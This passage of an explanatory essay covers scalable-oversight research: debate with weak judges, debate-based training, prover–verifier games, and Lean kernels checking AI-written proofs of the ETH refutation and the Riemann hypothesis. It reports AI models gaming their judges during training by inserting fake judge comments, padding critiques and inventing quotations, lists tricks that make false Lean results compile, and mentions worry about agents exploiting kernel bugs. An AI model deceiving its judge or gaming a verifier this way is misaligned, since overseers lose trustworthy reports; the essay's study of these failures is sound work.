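Elasky and colleagues avoided both problems. The judge saw the task and the proposed answer, and neither copy had to argue for an answer it considered wrong. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a task and defended its solution. In debate, another copy acted as a critic and could either agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were competitive programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which a program can grade.

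The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. For wrong solutions, the F1 score combines the share that the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are justified. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for correct solutions. The table shows how much higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

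| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

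In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by whether two conditions both hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. It is not enough for checking to be easier than solving. All five of the stronger models were better at judging solutions than at producing them, but in the last two pairings the critic was no better at judging solutions than the judge was alone.

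The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes an example of each outcome. In one programming problem, the code had to construct a tree with n points whose subtree sizes added up to a given number s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's code ruled out only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the code. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through the case of three points and a total of 3, which the code allowed. The total for three points has to be at least 5, so the judge rejected the code.

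In the other example, the critic correctly objected that the code gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, produced a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0 that wasn't in the code. It then rejected the objection with high confidence.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether or not it saw the replies that followed the critic's opening statement. Adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap on the programming tasks, so the benefit was not simply due to more computation. The benefit came from one criticism by a separate copy of the model, which is close to what Aletheia's Verifier provides.

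In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was also within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could use its verdict and leave out the judge. The judge matters when the developer does not trust the stronger model. But these critics had not been trained to win, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge would resist a critic trying to mislead it.

Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. In both failures, the critic had no advantage and the judge checked less, so it is unclear which mattered more. The gain also depends on the instructions. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen models fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

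### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with both people and language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers asked the judges for their opinion beforehand and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

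People chose the true statement 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, up from 41.3% before. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs, but guessing would have been right half the time, so these judges were still far from reliable. On related questions that the debaters had not discussed, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

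Among the language model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Both had much less room to improve than the human judges.

A debater may also win through presentation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies this by fixing the evidence and conclusion of each speech and varying only the style of argument that connects them, so any change in the verdict should come from how the debater argues.

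### Training a model through debate

The 2018 paper proposed debate as a training method, but most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested the training. They used maths problems with known answers but kept those answers out of the training, so the only reward came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training.

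Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It added fake comments from the judge or from a critic, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, this behaviour didn't appear in the later stages of training, and the judge's verdicts remained a reliable measure of correctness for much longer.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
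|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

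The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less space to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words, the critic made up quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made this weaker judge more reliable. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies, but their critics had not been under pressure to win.

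Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob with the correct labels. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. This suggests that the judge limited the results more than the critic's knowledge did.

They report that Wells and colleagues, working at the same time, had less success. In that experiment the generator also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became easier to fool during training. Opposed rewards therefore don't guarantee honest debate. They help when true objections win more easily than false ones, which depends on the judge and the rules.

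### Discussion and voting

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a procedure without a judge. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the system takes the majority answer. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed such a method in 2023 to improve factual accuracy and reasoning. The procedure is meant to produce agreement, so it doesn't reward a model for showing that another is wrong.

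An improvement from this procedure may come mostly from voting rather than discussion. If three models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time without any discussion. A fair test has to compare the discussion with a vote among the same number of separate answers.

Carro and colleagues compared voting and deliberation as ways to combine the judgments of several debate judges. For people, a weighted vote gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. No method of combining language-model judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with larger panels. When copies of one model deliberated, lone judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than lone judges with a wrong answer corrected it, even though the judges with the right answer were more confident. With a mixture of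 models, the pattern reversed.

In Yuxiang Wei and colleagues' experiment, the models that reviewed conference papers also moved closer to one another's ratings, but no closer to the human ratings. Agreement reached through discussion is weaker evidence than the same agreement between models that answered separately, because some of the models may just have adopted the others' answers.

### Prover–verifier games

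Another way to use opposed incentives is to train a generator to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced these prover–verifier games in 2021, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied them to language models in 2024. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes Kirchner's version, in which a "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions to school maths problems and a "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that look convincing. A smaller verifier learns to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones.

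The sneaky prover gives the verifier errors to practise on, rather than criticising the helpful prover's work as Bob would in a debate. As the verifier gets better at catching these errors, the helpful prover has to make its reasoning clear enough to pass. Kirchner and colleagues found that this made solutions easier to check than training for correct answers alone did, but the model solved somewhat fewer problems. The decoupled games mentioned earlier are meant to avoid this drop in performance.

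Recchia and colleagues point out that studies of these methods mostly record whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether it found the real error. DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to address the same problem. Recchia's team collected expert-marked solutions in fields including medicine, science and coding so that researchers can test whether a judge finds the real error.

They also raise a problem for any method that rewards a model for answers it can defend. Suppose two debaters must predict the next word in a document. A language model may be very good at this without being able to explain the many small patterns behind its choice. If another word is easier to argue for, training could teach the model to give that word instead. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about human experts, who are often justifiably confident in conclusions they could not prove to a layperson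 step by step.

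## The Exponential Time Hypothesis proofs: checked by software and by the same model

Long critiques and invented quotations can sway the judge in a debate, but they don't affect a proof kernel, the program that checks formal proofs in Lean. In 2026, AI models settled several famous problems with proofs written in Lean, so software could do part of the checking that a language model and human experts did for Aletheia.

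Two of these proofs concern the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted on 26 October 2026. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis was that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. AI models wrote both refutations, and software, other instances of the same models and outside readers checked different parts of them.

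### How a proof kernel works

Lean treats a proof as an object that the kernel can inspect. This theorem takes three lines:

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop)
    (f : A → B) (g : B → C) (a : A) : C :=
  g (f a)
```

The first line introduces three statements. Let A be "this number is divisible by 12", B "it is divisible by 6" and C "it is divisible by 3". The second line assumes a proof f that A implies B, a proof g that B implies C, and a proof a of A. It ends with the conclusion, C. The third line is the proof, which the kernel checks from the inside out:

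1. f turns a proof of A into a proof of B, and a is a proof of A, so "f a" is a proof of B.
2. g turns a proof of B into a proof of C, so "g (f a)" is a proof of C.
3. The theorem states C, so the kernel accepts.

If the third line were "g a", the kernel would reject it, because g takes a proof of B and a is a proof of A. The kernel checks millions of lines in the same way.

The kernel receives only the statement and the finished proof, which has to contain everything the check needs. Whether a person, a language model or a random search found the proof doesn't affect the check. The kernel has no beliefs about the subject, so it can't approve an error by sharing the false belief behind it, as a language model may.

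The checking software can have bugs, however. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* nevertheless puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code and recommends the strictest checks for them.

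The usual protection against kernel bugs is to run several kernels written by different people, since a bug in one will probably not be in the others. However, Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to treat such programs as fully independent. As de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's developers have therefore gone further with con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A bug in the compiler could still make con-leche accept a false proof, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

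### What a valid proof leaves open

When someone calls a result "verified in Lean", three questions need separate answers:

1. Does each step of the proof follow?
2. Does the formal theorem state what the paper claims?
3. Do the definitions in the theorem mean what mathematicians mean by those words?

The kernel answers only the first question. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with seven tiny Lean files. All seven compile, but only one, a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, is honest. The table shows how the other six work.

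| Apparent result | Trick | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | The file adds this as an axiom | Listing the axioms |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | A placeholder stands in for the proof | A compiler warning and the list of axioms |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | A setting turns off the kernel's check | Running a kernel on the stored proof |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | The number system contains only one number | Reading the statement |
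| 2 + 2 = 5 | The file redefines the plus sign | Reading the definitions |
| 1 is prime | The definition of "prime" omits the rule that a prime is at least 2 | Reading the definition |

Software can catch the first three tricks. The last three passed every kernel, including a separately written one, because the proofs do establish the statements in the files.

Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the theorem.

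A mistake that weakens a theorem is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* takes the claim that every prime above 2 is odd and adds the assumption that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from them. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) give a subtler example. The inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 holds whenever a and b are at least 0, but a formal version might require them to be at least 1. A proof of that version would be valid but wouldn't cover cases where a or b is less than 1.

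Such mismatches are common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the results. The Xena Project estimates that for about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

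### Who checked the ETH proofs

Lean's kernel confirmed that the steps follow in both companies' formal proofs. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) examines the other two questions, using the companies' papers and code repositories. Anthropic disclosed that AI models wrote its Lean proof and that other instances of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could check it, but wrote that it knew of nobody who had. OpenAI did not name anyone who had compared its formal statement with its paper.

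Anthropic compares this check to self-verification, and a shared misunderstanding could get past it. If Claude misunderstood how running time is normally defined, the paper and the formal statement could contain the same mistake, and another instance of Claude might see that they agree and approve both. A mistake about the hypothesis itself is unlikely, since it takes one sentence to state and, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume it or something stronger. A mistake in the details of the formal definitions is easier to imagine.

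Models cannot yet make this kind of comparison reliably. Mickus and Petkevičius cite results from LeanTrail, a tool for matching papers with Lean code. Of the formal statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted as capturing a paper's claim, 17.9% were weaker than the claim. GPT-6 Sol accepted no weaker statements, but it recognised only 52.4% of the correct ones. A developer could use GPT-6 Sol's approvals, but would need another way to check almost half of the correct statements.

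The definitions were a particular problem because a claim about running time depends on what counts as a computer. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a program that runs several fast computations and combines their results with simple operations on bits. Fortnow had not mentioned that the whole program is fast when presenting the proof, because on paper this is obvious. In Lean, someone has to prove it for a formal machine, which is very complicated.

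Both companies' Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while their papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. This difference probably doesn't invalidate the result. Moving a computation between standard machine models usually raises its running time to at most a fixed power, which only multiplies the exponent by a constant. But nobody had formalised this step when the proofs came out.

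Outside readers did some of the remaining work. Novaknown reports that Totó Busnello read both formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. On the day of the release, Carlos Toledo pointed out the gap between the machine models, and on 6 November he reported machine checks that closed it for both proofs. Claude agents wrote the connecting proofs. That does not matter for the steps that a kernel checked, but it does for the connecting steps that remained in ordinary prose. Toledo also acknowledged that no machine check shows that the formal version of ETH is the standard one, so a reader still has to judge that.

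Other researchers examined the result without going through the Lean code. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that ETH is false. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These proofs are a useful check because a mathematician can follow them using the ordinary meaning of the hypothesis. OpenAI also recruited the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to examine its paper, and Williams brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed ETH in 1999. The three had not issued a report by late November.

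### Two different time bounds

The theorem that Lean checked for OpenAI was slightly weaker than the one in its paper. Up to constant factors in the exponent, the two running times are:

- In the paper, 2 to the power n × log log n / √(log n)
- In Lean, 2 to the power n × (log log n)² / √(log n)

Under ETH, the factor multiplying n cannot fall below some fixed c > 0. The table shows this factor for increasing n, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants.

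| Number of variables n | Factor in the paper | Factor in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 1 | 4 |
| 2^256 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2^(2^32) | 0.0005 | 0.016 |

Either bound refutes ETH because both factors eventually fall below any positive c, though only for extremely large problems. Where the factor is above 1, the bound allows more time than trying all 2^n assignments.

This mismatch between the paper and its formal proof is harmless, and OpenAI's documentation mentioned it. But the kernel could not have shown that it was harmless, so a reader had to notice that the two formulas differ and work out that the weaker one is still strong enough.

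### Ten proofs and 218 definitions

How much a person still has to read depends on how the developers organise the proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured this for the ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August. The proofs took up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, so a person had to read about a quarter of one percent of the material to know what the kernel had established.

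But those statements contained 218 purpose-made definitions, even where Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, already had definitions of the same notions. The file on the closest vector problem, which is important in cryptography, had its own Turing machines and its own definition of NP. A reader therefore had to compare each new definition with the standard one, which takes an expert in the subject who also reads Lean. OpenAI recorded the review status of the whole release as "agent-reviewed". (Kallel and El Louadi note that this doesn't prove that no person ever read the statements.)

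Their main example is a dispute over OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about certain infinite groups. A critic objected that the groups did not satisfy one of the required conditions. Others found an apparent error in the objection, which itself seemed machine-written. The argument was still continuing four weeks later.

The example supports part of their case better than the rest. They report that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy it, and criticism of the supporting steps cannot succeed. The dispute mainly shows that people argued about something the software had already checked, though the 22 purpose-made definitions in that file were still a reason to consult an expert.

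Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine can check, even in principle, whether a formal statement matches an informal question. A mechanical comparison needs two formal statements, so someone would first have to formalise the question, and the same doubt would apply to that version. This seems right if the check must be as certain as a kernel's. It does not rule out that a language model could read a statement and judge it well, as an expert does. Such judgments would have a false acceptance rate, which researchers could measure.

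Developers can make the reading easier. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts its main theorems and every definition they need in one 170-line file. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code, but the team and an author of the original paper traced the main theorem's definitions down to Lean's basic notions. This check required one expert's knowledge of what the theorem was supposed to state, which no instance of the model could supply independently.

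### The checks of the Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. At 17 million lines, it was far longer than the ETH proofs, but its statement was much easier to check. The hypothesis is about where the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, can equal zero. Mathlib already contained a formal version that experts had examined, written by people who were not trying to make this proof succeed.

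The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put this statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, and several checkers by other developers in different programming languages accepted it. A day after the release, the communities certified both the statement and the proof.

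| Question | OpenAI's ETH proof | Anthropic's ETH proof | Riemann hypothesis proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the steps follow? | Lean's kernel | Lean's kernel | Lean's kernel and several others |
| Does the formal theorem match the claim? | No named reader at OpenAI, and the time bounds differ | AI models | Two programs, using Mathlib's statement |
| Are the definitions standard? | Outside readers, in part | Outside readers, in part | Experts who had examined Mathlib's statement |

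Claude was involved in both the proof and its checking. It wrote con-leche, and Sutherland (2026) used Claude Code to run checks on the day of the release, as described in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The checks covered all 175,187 modules and confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Claude's dual role matters little here, because ordinary programs produced the results and other people could run them again. By contrast, when Anthropic's models compared an ETH proof with a paper, the verdict came from the models themselves.

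Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis about a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the statements of this hypothesis were written for the release, so readers could not simply compare them with Mathlib's. In two of them, a single strict inequality excludes known zeros that do not count against the hypothesis. If the inequality had allowed those zeros, the statement would have been false and could not have been proved. A condition that excluded too many zeros would have been harder to notice, because the resulting weaker theorem could still have been proved.

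### Knowledge or deference

Some mathematicians doubt that they know a theorem is true just because a kernel has accepted its proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He thinks he does not know a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. He cites the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every claim. Lean automates the skeptic's resistance, but the person who accepts its result has not gone through the argument.

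Experts do defer in this way. For example, one of OpenAI's results strengthened a theorem on quantum games that Henry Yuen had proved in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the new proof was correct because there was reportedly a Lean version, and he expected to need more time to understand it.

Friedman seems right that a certificate does not give anyone understanding. But relying on a kernel is different from relying on a person's word or a model's assurance that its answer is correct. A kernel would almost certainly reject an invalid proof, and anyone with a copy of the proof can run the check, though it may need a very large computer. When Anthropic asked the writer of the Xena Project post to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with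 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, so most people would have to take his word for the result.

Kallel and El Louadi observe that a mathematician who works through a proof usually notices if the theorem's statement is odd, because following the steps requires understanding the objects. A kernel removes the need to read the steps, so this incidental check on the statement is lost. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, and five mathematicians published a version of the proof in their own words the same day. Writing it took more work than running a kernel, but it settled all three questions at once.

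### What could serve as a kernel elsewhere

A kernel needs a precise claim, fixed rules, and evidence it can check without other information. Outside mathematics, software comes closest to meeting these conditions. A developer can prove in Lean that a program meets its specification, and the kernel can check the proof regardless of who wrote the program.

The specification then raises the same problem as a theorem's statement. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the specification does not require the output to contain the same items as the input. Kallel and El Louadi recommend giving named people the job and the time to review specifications, since developers are most likely to skip this step.

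Tests are a weaker substitute for a proof because they cover only the inputs someone tried, while a proof covers every input the theorem describes. For financial models and companies' rules for complying with regulations, even a partial formal specification may be hard to write, so people still have to do most of the judging.

A kernel can check a proof using only the proof itself, but most factual claims have no equivalent check. No chain of valid steps from agreed axioms could have shown that the court decision "Varghese" was invented, because that required the court's own records. A language model can write out its reasons for a historical or medical claim in as much detail as a formal proof, and a program could confirm that the conclusion follows from them, but the premises would still need evidence from elsewhere.
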